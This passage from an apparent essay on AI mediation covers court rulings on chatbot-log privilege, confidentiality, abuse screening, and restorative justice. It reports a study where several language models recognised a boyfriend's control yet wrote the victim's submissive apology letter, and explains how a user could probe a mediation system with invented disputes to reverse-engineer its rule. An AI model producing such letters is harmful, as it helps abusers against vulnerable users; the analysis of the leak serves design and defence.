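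In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude. He said the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but the test was whether he sought it from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Passing the documents to his lawyers later could not make them privileged. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

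The work-product doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. Rakoff read it as mainly protecting lawyers' thinking, so he found that it did not cover documents that Heppner produced on his own initiative and that did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced this result in court, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, decided *Warner v. Gilbarco* the other way. Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that he refused to let the defendants see AI material that the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had prepared for her case. He called AI programs "tools, not persons" and warned that if uploading information waived protection, almost no modern way of drafting a document would be safe. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* adds that his ruling covered both her questions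 to ChatGPT and its answers.

In the Colorado case *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed with Patti that the doctrine can protect people without lawyers, because the federal civil rule covers material prepared by a party, whether or not a lawyer was involved. She differed from Rakoff on privacy, reasoning that Gmail users' messages pass through Google, yet nobody thinks those users have given up all confidentiality. She thought the case for privacy might be stronger for chatbots, because their design invites people to confide in them.

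Two state courts protected litigants' chatbot conversations in June. A Texas business court held that a litigant's ChatGPT conversations were attorney work product and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A day later, in the New York case *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) followed Dominguez Braswell and quashed a subpoena sent directly to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts and uploads and the chatbot's replies.

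Gregg and Clinton (2026), in *AI Discovery After Heppner*, point out that the Michigan, Colorado and New York cases were civil and involved people without lawyers, whereas Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges. Courts could therefore follow all four results, though the judges disagree about how much privacy a chatbot user can expect. The rulings that protected users relied on the work-product doctrine, and none treated a conversation with a chatbot as a conversation with a lawyer.

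All of this applies to mediation only by analogy. Attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells her own lawyer in confidence, while mediation privilege also covers what opponents say in front of each other and has its own waiver rules. The analogy still has some value because, according to the drafters' notes, the mediation privilege draws heavily on attorney-client privilege and judges are likely to consult attorney-client cases. Rakoff's point that Claude is not an attorney is easy to apply here, since Claude isn't a mediator under the Act either. His point about Anthropic's privacy policy is less relevant, because the Act doesn't make the privilege depend on whether the parties kept their statements confidential.

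The later rulings would help Ana less than they seem to. Work-product protection applies only to material prepared for litigation, and Dominguez Braswell noted that people typically lose it by disclosing the material to an adversary. In an American court, Ana might be able to protect a private chat about how to defend against Ben's claim, but she could hardly protect what she typed into a group chat with him.

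### Ombuds records and chat logs

Ombuds programs avoid keeping records because nobody can subpoena a record that doesn't exist. Under the American Bar Association's *Organizational Ombuds Practices Act* (2026), the model law that the association endorsed in February, an ombuds program creates no permanent records containing confidential information and promptly destroys any temporary ones. Confidential information includes notes, calendar entries, phone logs and the identity of a visitor. If a manager asks whether an employee has been to see the ombuds, the ombuds typically neither confirms nor denies it. The ombuds holds the privilege, so the employee can't waive it, even if she wants the ombuds to testify for her.

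The model law allows an ombuds to disclose confidential information in a few situations, such as when she sees an imminent risk of serious harm or when the law expressly requires it, but she must disclose as little as possible. The drafters wanted a statute because the present protection is uncertain. Ombuds have sometimes avoided testifying by relying on a judge-made privilege, but some jurisdictions don't recognize such privileges, and elsewhere an ombuds has to persuade the court on the facts of each case.

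A chatbot normally saves the conversation word for word. If it has a memory feature, it may also carry details into later chats. The provider has a copy, and an employer that supplies the account may be able to read it. An employee who tells a workplace chatbot about her manager has created the kind of record that an ombuds tries to avoid. Anyone who can unlock her phone can also read it, which could be dangerous if she lives with an abusive partner.

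Deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the provider's copy. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, let OpenAI's Codex program work with Airbnb's confidential files on his hard drive. He insisted he had uploaded nothing, but on 2 December 2026 a magistrate judge held that giving the program access to the files amounted to submitting them to an AI tool. The court's protective order allowed this only if Tillman first certified several safeguards in writing, including that he could delete the files from the tool. He said he could erase his own folder but could not vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems. Ana would be in the same position if Ben asked her to confirm that his messages were gone.

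Some ombuds offices keep their cases out of AI systems. MWI, which provides ombuds services to organizations, forbids its ombuds to enter sensitive information or anything that could identify a visitor or organization. It also bans AI note-takers from meetings with visitors because they create records. If a visitor's own note-taker can't be turned off, the ombuds should pause and offer a phone call instead. The Virginia Judicial System is less strict with mediators, advising them to tell the parties about the technology's limitations and risks. Rules like these govern what the professional does, so a visitor can still type everything said in a meeting into ChatGPT afterwards.

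### How a fixed rule gives away a bottom line

Suppose an AI intermediary handles the bargaining over how much of the £900 Ana will keep. She tells it privately that she would accept £300, and Ben tells it privately that he would let her keep up to £500. The system always proposes the midpoint, so it suggests £400. It has told no lie about either person's bottom line, and it has kept both figures to itself. But if Ben knows the rule, he can work backwards from his own figure:

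- Proposal = (Ana's figure + Ben's figure) ÷ 2
- Ana's figure = 2 × £400 − £500 = £300

Ana can find Ben's figure in the same way (2 × £400 − £300 = £500). Dividing the gap in another fixed proportion would not hide the figures. If the system always went 60% of the way from Ana's figure to Ben's, it would propose £420, and Ben could still work out Ana's £300 with slightly more arithmetic.

Ben can now turn down £400 and hold out for £310, knowing that Ana would rather take it than have no deal. If they both expect this, they have a reason to mislead the system from the start. Ana might claim that she needs at least £420, and Ben that he can't go above £380. The system would then report an impasse, even though both would have accepted any figure from £300 to £500.

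A human mediator who favored midpoints would run the same risk, but people would struggle to discover her habit. Most of them meet her only once, and she probably doesn't treat every case alike. Somebody would need both sides' confidential figures from several disputes to work out her rule.

With software, Ben can invent both sides of a dispute. He opens two accounts, enters £300 and £500, and gets £400. Then he changes the first figure to £200 and gets £350. After a few more trials he knows the rule, and he can post it online for other users. A letting agent with fifty deposit disputes a year has a good reason to do this, but a tenant in her first dispute probably won't think of it.

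A language model without a programmed formula is less predictable, so Ben's estimate of Ana's figure would be rougher. But he could run a few hundred invented disputes through the model to look for the pattern, and run them again if the provider updates it.

### Remedies

No one appears to have published tests of ways to prevent this leak in AI mediation, but we can estimate with arithmetic what some of them could achieve.

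An obvious first step is to have one copy of the system talk to Ana and another to Ben, with neither able to access the other's conversation, so that Ben's copy can't accidentally quote Ana to him. But some part of the system has to compare their two figures to see whether a deal is possible. If that part announces the midpoint, Ben can still use his own figure to work out Ana's £300.

Ben can infer less from a less exact proposal. His own limit is £500, and the table shows what he could infer if the system suggested £400 under each of four rules, assuming he knows which rule the system uses.

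| How the system arrives at £400 | What Ben can infer about Ana's minimum |
|---|---|
| Exact midpoint | Exactly £300 |
| Midpoint rounded to the nearest £100 | Between £200 and £400 |
| Random figure between the two limits | £400 or less |
| Figure based on repair quotes, which both then accept privately | £400 or less |

Rounding the midpoint works better than one might expect, because working backwards from it doubles the uncertainty. Proposing a range may not work at all. If the system suggests "£350 to £450" and always centers the range on the midpoint, Ben can find the center and work backwards from there. A range that runs from Ana's limit to Ben's reveals both limits.

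The random figure protects Ana only if the system draws it once and keeps to it. If Ben can keep asking for new suggestions, they will never fall below her minimum but will sometimes come close. If every figure in the range is equally likely, the lowest of 20 suggestions would average about £310. Chance also decides who does well, since Ana might keep £310 or £490 on the same facts. Some people would accept that as they accept a coin toss, but the system should tell them beforehand.

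In the approach in the table's last row, the system proposes a figure based on repair quotes and other facts that Ana and Ben can both see, without using their bottom lines. It asks each of them privately whether they would accept the figure, and announces a deal only if both say yes. Human mediators call this a mediator's proposal. If Ben says no, he learns nothing about Ana's answer. If both say yes to £400, he learns that her minimum was £400 or less, but by then they have a deal. The risky case is when he says yes and Ana says no, because he then knows that she wants more than £400. The system shouldn't then try £410 and £420, since each answer would narrow down her minimum.

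This method will sometimes fail to reach a deal that was possible, because a figure based on repair costs may fall outside the range both sides would accept. For a dispute like Ana and Ben's, that seems better than having users learn to lie to the system.

Other remedies protect against outsiders but don't address the midpoint. Running the whole system on a user's own device would keep the conversation from the provider, but if that device were Ana's laptop, Ben's secrets would be on it. Storing only the files locally isn't enough, as Tillman found out. Investigators with a warrant can also seize a laptop, as they seized Heppner's documents from his home.

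Deletion limits what someone can later hack or subpoena. It should follow a fixed schedule that both people know from the start, because someone who expects a lawsuit may have a legal duty to preserve evidence and could get into trouble for deleting a chat at that point. Deletion can also destroy evidence that a party needs. If the system lied to Ben about Ana's minimum, the log may be his only proof. The Uniform Mediation Act lifts the privilege for evidence about a mediator's professional misconduct, but this exception won't help Ben if the log has been deleted.

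A provider can promise users by contract that it won't train on their conversations or let its staff read them, and that it will warn them if it receives a subpoena. Such terms may also help in court. Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI, Protective Orders* (2026) reports that the order in *Morgan* permits AI use with certain confidentiality measures. Dominguez Braswell told the plaintiff he could not put confidential material into standard ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Kelly thinks a mediator who used a system with assured confidentiality might get a better ruling on waiver, though he says this is far from guaranteed.

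No contract lets a provider ignore a valid court order. In a state with the Uniform Mediation Act, people worried about a later lawsuit would therefore be safer with a human mediator who conducts the mediation herself and uses the software as a tool under strict terms.

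## Power imbalance, abuse and the duty to screen

Confidentiality does little for someone who is too frightened to speak. Suppose Ana is afraid of Ben and agrees to return all £900 because she wants him out of the flat without a scene. The mediator didn't lie, argue for any outcome or reveal any secrets, but Ana still didn't choose those terms freely.

### Where one party's advantage comes from

A power imbalance exists when one party can influence the outcome of a dispute much more than the other. It can come from money, as when Ana holds the deposit and can wait, while Ben needs £600 by the first of the month. It can also come from information, if Ana knows what a court would probably award for a burnt worktop and Ben doesn't. A more fluent party can tell a clearer story, and a manager has the advantage of status over a new employee. In online talks, the party who is more comfortable with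 the software also has an advantage.

Fear is harder to make up for than ignorance. A repairer's quote can make up for Ben's ignorance about worktops, but someone who expects to suffer for saying no may be unable to refuse, even if they are rich, articulate and well informed.

Each party can also have an advantage over the other. Ana has the money, but Ben may be better at arguing, so a mediator can't always tell who the weaker party is. Under the 2025 family standards of the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts, the mediator must address whatever might keep either party from taking part meaningfully, whether that is abuse or trouble with the technology, and doesn't have to decide which party is weaker.

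Smith (1996), in *Danger-Inequality of Resources Present*, examined the claim that unequal resources make environmental mediation unfair, and found that it rested mostly on anecdotes and theory. Smith concluded that the danger may be smaller than critics say, partly because a party that lacks the resources to mediate will usually choose another route. This reasoning is plausible for a developer and a campaign group, but it fails when one party is afraid of the other, because she may agree to mediate out of fear of what will happen if she refuses.

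### Whether a mediator may correct it

In 1981 two American scholars disagreed about whether a mediator is responsible for the fairness of the result. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, wrote that people judge a labor mediator by whether the parties are pleased and the bargain holds. He thought this too narrow for disputes over land and water, where an agreement can harm people who took no part in the negotiation, including future generations. He argued that environmental mediators should also worry about missed gains, long-term effects and bad precedents, and should want agreements to be "just and stable". He accepted that these mediators would have to intervene more forcefully and might no longer look neutral.

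In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, Stulberg (1981) replied that such a person would no longer be a mediator. One of Susskind's examples was a congressman who had publicly taken a position on a water project near Denver before he mediated the dispute over it. Stulberg pointed out that the parties might hide their real limits from someone who had taken a side and could hurt them in Washington. He also asked who had authorized a mediator to block a deal because it was not the best possible one, and how she could know which one was.

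Stulberg does expect the mediator to challenge the parties, though. If an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, she should press them on whether it is lawful, whether they would accept the principle for everyone and whether it is in their interest. If they persist, she can withdraw. He described withdrawing as a decision she makes as a moral agent, outside her role as mediator. Three decades later, Stulberg (2012) still defended neutrality as what keeps a mediator from being a bully or a philosopher-king.

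Both scholars would therefore let a mediator ask hard questions and refuse to help with some agreements. They differ on whether she may pursue a result of her own. Susskind's best cases involve people who are not in the room, and a domestic quarrel affects few such people apart from children. Stulberg's point about trust applies to Ana and Ben, who would tell a mediator less if they thought she had already decided what was fair. But his view works only if both Ana and Ben can bargain. If Ana is too afraid to refuse anything, a mediator who helps them reach agreement is helping Ben get what he wants.

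The 2025 standards come closer to Stulberg's view, since the parties still choose the terms. They go further than he did on withdrawal, which he left to the mediator's conscience, by making it part of her professional role. She should consider ending the process if the parties are about to make an agreement that she reasonably believes to be unconscionable (roughly, shockingly one-sided) or unsafe.

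### Warnings about informal justice

Other critics thought the informal setting itself could favor the stronger party. Rifkin (1984) reported that most criticism of informal justice concerned its potential for manipulation. In *Fairness and Formality* (1985), Richard Delgado and colleagues drew on social psychology research to argue that people are more likely to act on prejudice in private, informal settings than in a courtroom, where rules and ceremony remind them to be fair. They thought the risk was greatest when someone from a less powerful group is in a dispute with someone from a more powerful one over a personal matter.

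In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), Trina Grillo raised a related concern about divorcing women whom courts had ordered into mediation. A woman might have to negotiate face to face with a husband she feared. Some mediators also discouraged anger and talk about the past, so she couldn't explain why she objected to an arrangement. Defenders of mediation answered that Grillo's stories were about bad mediators, and that many of the problems would exist without mediation. Both replies have some force, but neither helps a woman who has a bad mediator and isn't allowed to leave.

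Software that softens messages could easily repeat the fault that Grillo described. Suppose Ana writes, "It scares me when you bang on my door at night," and the system changes this to "I'd appreciate it if you knocked more quietly." The new message is more polite, but it leaves out Ana's fear, which is the most important fact in the dispute. The system should therefore never remove a statement of fear, and should treat one as a reason to ask the writer privately whether she is safe.

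### What the family standards require

Coercive control is a pattern of conduct that subordinates another person's will through intimidation, isolation, intrusion or violence. The sociologist Evan Stark called it a "condition of unfreedom", as *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence* recounts. It can continue without any recent assault, so a mediator who asks only about violence may miss it. The 2025 standards set out what she has to do instead:

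1. Before asking anyone to consent to mediation, she meets each party separately and confidentially, and asks about past or present abuse, including coercive control.
2. If abuse seems possible, she looks into its nature and context. She asks each party privately whether they would be safe, could make their own decisions and would have access to information and the applicable law.
3. With each party, she considers changes such as separate rooms or remote sessions. If these wouldn't be enough, she helps them look for another way to resolve the dispute.
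4. She keeps watching for signs of abuse throughout, even if the first interviews revealed none.
5. She suspends or ends the mediation if she reasonably believes that someone can't take part safely and effectively, and she tries to do so in a way that reduces the risk of harm afterwards.

The mediator screens for abuse before asking for consent. If asked for consent first, a frightened person might give it because the other party expected her to, and would then have to explain why she had changed her mind. Mediators are also not allowed to take family cases without specific training in recognizing domestic abuse.

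One tool for the first step is the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC), which Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and Applegate published in 2010. An interviewer asks each parent in private whether the other has ever done specific things, such as controlling whom they see, stalking them, making threats, or using physical or sexual violence, and whether it happened in the past year. Specific questions work better than "Were you abused?" because many people don't use that word for what happened to them. A 2014 study by Pokman and colleagues supported the tool's reliability and validity.

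### A trial of mediation after partner violence

Screening is useful only if a safer process is available afterwards. Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*, tested two protected forms of mediation at a court in Washington, DC. Specially trained staff screened all parents the court referred to mediation and identified cases in which the reported violence made joint mediation inappropriate (Shack, 2021, *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence, Shuttle and Videoconference*). The trial excluded parents in immediate danger, open child abuse cases and same-sex couples, who were too few to study.

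The researchers randomly assigned 67 cases to ordinary litigation, 64 to shuttle mediation and 65 to video mediation. In both kinds of mediation, the parents stayed in separate rooms of the same building. Parents in shuttle mediation never saw or spoke to each other. Those in video mediation could see each other on a screen, but either could turn the equipment off, and the mediator took regular breaks to check whether both were comfortable continuing.

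Parents felt safer in mediation than in litigation, and 87% thought the process suited their case, compared with 76% of those who went to court. Cases that returned to court took three times as long to resolve. Parents reached agreement about twice as often in shuttle mediation (43%) as by video (22%). Mediated cases were also more likely to end with a document covering how the parents would communicate (56%, against 31%), but differed little in safety provisions such as supervised handovers of the children.

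Most of these advantages had disappeared a year later. *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues, 2021) found no significant differences between the three groups in satisfaction, continuing violence, conflict, parenting or the children's functioning. Court records showed no significant difference in further litigation or charges for violence. However, parents who had mediated by video reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress from the violence than those in the shuttle group.

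The trial is good evidence against a rule that nobody with a violent partner should mediate. It is weaker evidence that mediation is as safe as court, because 196 cases are too few to rule out a difference in rare but serious attacks. The conditions were also unusually protective. Both parents had independently agreed to take part, the mediators had two extra days of training, and the building had guards, metal detectors and panic buttons. We can't assume from this trial that a chatbot on Ana's phone would do as well.

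### Which steps an AI system can perform

An AI system could handle much of the questioning in separate chats, giving each person as much time as they need. Some people also disclose more to a machine. A 2015 meta-analysis by Hussain and colleagues found that people were more likely to report partner violence on a computerized questionnaire than in a face-to-face interview. Those questionnaires were not conversational, so the finding may not fully apply to chatbots. But embarrassment and fear of a stranger's reaction are plausible reasons why people reported less in interviews, and the same reasons could lead them to disclose more to a chatbot.

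Software is also well suited to continued monitoring, because it can repeat the safety questions before every session and detect when someone who used to write long messages starts answering only "fine". Keeping people apart is even simpler, because two separate chats can replace the two rooms of shuttle mediation.

An AI mediator can't easily confirm who is typing. If Ben controls Ana's phone, he can answer her screening questions himself and say that she isn't afraid. If he is sitting beside her, she may give the same answers. A human mediator who screens by telephone has some of the same difficulty, but she can hear a voice in the background and ask Ana to come to an office alone. The AI system could reduce the risk by offering Ana a phone call with a person. It can't remove the risk by asking "Are you alone?", since Ana would have to say yes if Ben were watching.

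The system also can't detect what happens after the chat, when Ben might find a record of her answers. The questions should therefore never appear in a group chat, trigger notifications or stay in a history that another person could open.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues designed hypothetical agents, including one that would meet the parties beforehand while a human kept the final say. They warned that in cases of interpersonal violence, this agent might fail to detect when a case was beyond its abilities, and that a misjudgment could damage the parties' trust in the mediator. Mae, one of the mediators they interviewed, said that AI is still not good at reading subtle nonverbal cues. Her objection is stronger for text chats, which have no such cues.

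The way a system ends a mediation can reveal that one party has disclosed abuse. If it tells both parties that it is stopping "for safety reasons", Ben will know that Ana said something. A vaguer message such as "This dispute needs a human mediator" is better, but only if the system also sends it in many cases that don't involve abuse, such as when the sum is large or the law is complicated. Otherwise, Ben could soon learn what it means. The system should also ask Ana whether she can safely receive the contact details of a domestic abuse service and, if so, give them to her privately.

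### How well language models recognize abuse

Language models assess abuse well when it is explicit. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) turned 50 people's survey answers about partner violence into short case descriptions. Two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, identified the violence in all 50. GPT-4 matched the survivors' own ratings of its severity in 88% of cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet in 86%.

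But the descriptions mentioned isolation, insults and assaults directly, and people in trouble often don't. Vowels and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation of Amanda, a therapy chatbot, which detected only a minority of the risks that a human coder identified. In their new experiments, they tested a version that used a second model to monitor for risk and a third to conduct a structured assessment. That version usually completed the assessment, but the conversations were simulated.

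Models' results differ much more on ambiguous accounts. For *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) collected 475 Reddit posts about relationships and rewrote each with every combination of male and female victim and perpetrator. The four models detected partner violence in 12% to 40% of the posts, depending on the model and the genders. When both people were women, Llama 4 detected it in 40% of the posts and OpenAI's model in 15%.

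No experts had judged the posts, so the experiment can't give an error rate for either model. But the gap means that on at least a quarter of the posts, Llama answered yes and OpenAI's model did not, and they can't both be right about those. All four models were also less likely to detect violence when the perpetrator was a woman. A chatbot might therefore be less likely to recognize that Ana was controlling Ben than that Ben was controlling Ana.

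Recognizing abuse doesn't guarantee good advice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed chatbots' answers to survivors' questions about problems such as spyware, tracking and hijacked accounts. The answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The experts found 81% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and 60% lacked a critical safety warning. Some answers recommended a VPN to people worried about spyware already on their phone, but a VPN only hides internet traffic from outsiders and doesn't stop spyware on the device. Some of the 114 survivors who assessed the answers complained that the advice ignored the risk that the abuser would escalate.

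These models are now old, and newer ones may give better technical advice. But the researchers had told all four to put survivors' safety first, so a careless prompt doesn't fully explain the failures.

The most relevant recent test uses a request that resembles ordinary relationship help. In *Same violence, different answer*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) gave seven models a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her location. She refused, he got upset, and she now wants help writing a letter that apologizes, accepts all the blame and promises to comply. They sent variants of the message in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. The table shows how often each model declined to write a letter that gave in to him.

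| Model | Declined in English | Declined in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 96% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 66% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 0% |

Several models recognized the problem and wrote the letter anyway. Of the letters the last five models wrote, 67% came in a reply that described the boyfriend's conduct as control. One Gemini reply told the woman that his argument was a form of manipulation, then drafted a letter, the only part he would see, in which she agreed to share her location.

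His excuse also affected how often the same five models declined. They declined 67% of the time when he said he wanted to protect her, but only 45% when he spoke of love, and no more often when he said an ex had cheated on him. So a controlling person who presents himself as the injured party gets no extra scrutiny.

Declining may not always be right, since the woman asked for the letter and the decision is hers. Lyu and colleagues answer that an advocate would help her think it through and leave her free to decide, which a model can do without writing an admission of fault in her name. This seems right for the letter in the test. But the test included no comparable couple whose location sharing was harmless, so a model that refused every such letter would have scored perfectly.

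None of these four studies included ordinary quarrels that experts had confirmed as harmless, so they don't show how often a model raises a false alarm. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 quarrels involve coercive control, and that a system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would correctly flag 45 quarrels, miss 5 and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask questions in private, but not to accuse anybody.

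### Ben asks for help to "calm Ana down"

Suppose Ben writes to a chatbot, "Ana's really worked up and she's telling everyone about our fights. Help me calm her down." The chatbot suggests he tell her, "I'm sorry you're upset. Let's keep this between us and sort it out tonight."

In one version of the story, Ana shouted at Ben after another sleepless night and told their friends he was a thief. He is embarrassed and wants to make peace. The message is a little clumsy, but it might help.

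In another version, everything Ben typed to the chatbot is still true, but he has been reading her phone and standing in her doorway until she agrees with him. She has finally told a friend, and Ben wants her to stop. In this version, "keep this between us" cuts her off from help, and "tonight" means she has to face him alone.

The threat depends on what happened before, so the wording won't reveal which version is real. *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence* recounts an example of a man who beat his wife while telling her never to go against his will. Years after the beatings stopped, any sign of his disapproval might still frighten her. A tone filter would not flag "I'm disappointed in you," even though the message might frighten her.

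The chatbot could ask Ben what happened, what Ana has asked him to do and whether she seems afraid of him. These are good questions, but he may lie, or believe that he is the victim. Refusing to help would also be a mistake, because most people who write such a message probably want to apologize.

It is better to write a message that would be reasonable in both versions: "I'm sorry about the noise. I'll use a headset from tonight. If you want to talk about the deposit, choose a time, and bring someone if you like." This offers a change that doesn't depend on her reply and leaves her free to ignore Ben or involve a friend. If he objects to the part about bringing someone, that is useful information for the chatbot, but not enough to call him an abuser.

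An AI mediator should refuse to help a user to find out where his partner is, to stop her from talking to others or to persuade her to withdraw a complaint. If he says that she is scared of him, it should stop drafting messages to her and suggest a service for people worried about their own behavior. Developers can't assume that existing safeguards would do this. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) found that four of six widely used chatbots almost never declined to write justifications for abusing a partner.

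If the same system also talks to Ana, it can ask her privately, before passing on anything from Ben, whether she wants to hear from him at all.

### When AI creates the imbalance

AI can also give one party a new advantage. Suppose Ana pays for one of the best models and knows how to use it. She uploads the texts and photographs, asks for the three weakest points in Ben's claim, and has it draft a reply to each. Ben asks a free chatbot, "Is it fair that she keeps my deposit?" and gets a few general paragraphs. If they then enter an AI mediation, she has something close to a lawyer's brief.

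Under the family standards, when only one party has a lawyer in the room, the mediator should consider the disparity and may pause the session, bring in a support person or end the mediation. The same responses would suit a mediation in which only one side has a capable AI adviser. A ban on such advisers would be hard to enforce and would hurt people like a tenant with limited English, for whom a chatbot may remove a larger disadvantage than it creates.

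A mediation system could instead offer both parties the same help. It could ask Ana and Ben the same questions about dates, photographs and costs, so that neither has to know what to ask for, and limit the length of their statements so that she can't overwhelm him with text. Stulberg would have little objection, since none of this favors a particular result. It would be different if the system detected that Ben was losing and began inventing better arguments for him alone.

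However, equal access doesn't guarantee equal protection. If two women used the same DeepSeek model at the same price, the one who wrote in Chinese would be far more likely to get the apology letter.

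## Accountability and repair: what restorative justice asks

The woman in that test was about to apologize for something that wasn't her fault. In many quarrels, though, somebody did do wrong and ought to admit it, and restorative justice starts from that premise.

Suppose Ben admits that his gaming kept Ana awake for months after he had twice promised to stop. A mediator might treat his gaming and her sleep as competing interests and help them agree on a quiet hour. That would be useful, but it would reduce two broken promises to a scheduling problem. Marder and Chapman's article on restorative justice in Europe describes a process for working out what harm somebody did, what needs it created and whose obligation it is to meet them. The obligation here is mostly Ben's, so treating them as equally responsible would be unfair to Ana.

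Ben's needs still count. The facilitator remains impartial and, under the Council of Europe's 2018 recommendation, must make sure that Ana and Ben treat each other with respect. Ben has admitted only the noise. He still says that the burn on the worktop was there when he moved in, so that issue remains a matter for mediation. An AI intermediary would have to treat the noise as a harm and the burn as a disagreement within the same conversation. Otherwise it would ask Ana to prove what Ben has already admitted, or have him apologize for a burn he may not have caused.

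### Conditions for a restorative process

As in mediation, both people must consent freely and can withdraw at any time, and the facilitator must first explain their rights, the process and its possible consequences. They must also normally agree on the basic facts, which is risky for an offender. ECOSOC's Basic Principles therefore say that taking part must not count as evidence of guilt in later legal proceedings. A chatbot can't promise Ben that protection. If he types that he burnt the worktop, Ana might be able to show a court what he wrote.

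The Council of Europe also wants facilitators to have enough time to prepare each person, assess the risks and follow up afterwards. Facilitators should work at a pace both people can manage and stop if someone's safety requires it. This calls for the same screening for abuse as in mediation. They need training before they start and throughout their careers, and advanced training and experience for serious or sensitive cases.

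Practice often falls short of this. *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people* (Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed interviews and other qualitative research on how programs run. Short-term funding led to staff turnover and lower quality, and gaps in training made the process less fair. Poor logistics and one-sided conversations put victims off.

The agreement should contain only fair, achievable and proportionate actions, and it may contain none if the conversation was enough. If someone breaks the agreement, the case goes back to the restorative program under the Basic Principles, or to the courts where national law requires it. The breach should not by itself justify a harsher sentence.

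San Francisco's Make-it-Right program gives teenagers a strong reason to keep their promises. *The Impacts of the Make-it-Right Program on Recidivism* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2022) describes how young people aged 13 to 17 who would otherwise face felony charges prepare extensively, then meet the person they harmed or a surrogate. They accept responsibility and agree on how to repair the harm. If they do what they agreed, prosecutors never file the charges, and if they don't, they face an ordinary prosecution. An AI intermediary doesn't have that kind of power over Ben, and probably shouldn't, so it can only remind him.

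### What the trials found

The strongest evidence concerns face-to-face conferences. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten randomized trials in Australia, Britain and the United States, with 1,879 offenders. In each trial, victims and offenders had agreed to meet before the researchers decided at random whether they would.

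In a typical conference, everyone sits in a circle. The offender describes what he did, then the victim and the others describe how the crime affected them or someone close to them. Everyone, including the offender, then suggests ways to repair the harm. The facilitator writes up the agreement while the participants have refreshments and talk informally. The meeting lasts one to three hours or more.

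Over two years, offenders in the conference groups had fewer repeat convictions or arrests, by 0.155 standard deviations on average. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = .001). Conference groups reoffended less in nine of the ten trials, although only one result was statistically significant by itself. In the tenth, a trial with young property offenders in Canberra, reoffending rose. Strang and colleagues suspect that the conferences seriously harmed the many Aboriginal offenders in that trial. A format that helps most people can evidently be bad for some groups, and a developer who used one script everywhere could do similar harm on a larger scale.

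The differences for victims were much larger. The table compares victims by whether the researchers assigned their cases to a conference.

| What victims reported | Conference | No conference |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with how the system handled the case (Canberra) | 60% | 46% |
| Received an apology (Canberra) | 72% | 19% |
| Thought the apology sincere (UK robbery) | 79% | 11% |
| Thought the apology sincere (UK burglary) | 57% | 7% |
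| Would harm the offender if they could (Canberra violence) | 9% | 45% |

These comparisons are less reliable than those for reoffending. The trials randomly assigned offenders or cases, not victims, and at two of the three UK sites researchers interviewed victims in fewer than half of the cases without a conference. Courts also rarely arrange apologies, so almost any meeting would have produced more of them. The results are still good evidence that many victims want an apology and can get one they believe is sincere by meeting the offender. The review also found that victims who had expected a conference that never took place were among the least satisfied, which is a warning for anyone who offers such meetings.

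Later research makes it less certain, though still plausible, that restorative justice reduces reoffending. *Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Principles in Juvenile Justice* (2017), an American meta-analysis, found smaller effects in randomized studies than in others and called the evidence equivocal. The Make-it-Right trial, reported in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2024), was more encouraging. It randomly assigned 143 young people to the program or to prosecution. The program lowered the chance of a new arrest within six months by 19 percentage points, or 44%, and a difference remained four years later.

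The most recent review, by Skinner and colleagues, covers 71 studies of children and young people. Reoffending was 12% lower among those assigned to restorative justice and 15% lower among those who completed it. But most of the studies were weak, and most compared young people who avoided prosecution with others who didn't. Since prosecution can itself lead to more offending, restorative justice may explain only part of the difference.

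Programs did better when they were more fully restorative, for example by including time to prepare or involving supporters and community members. A private chat between Ben and an AI system leaves out both groups.

### Whether an apology has to cost something

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot to write an apology to Ana and sends her the four graceful sentences it produces. Many people would feel that she has received very little, because they think an apology has value only if it is the giver's own and takes some effort.

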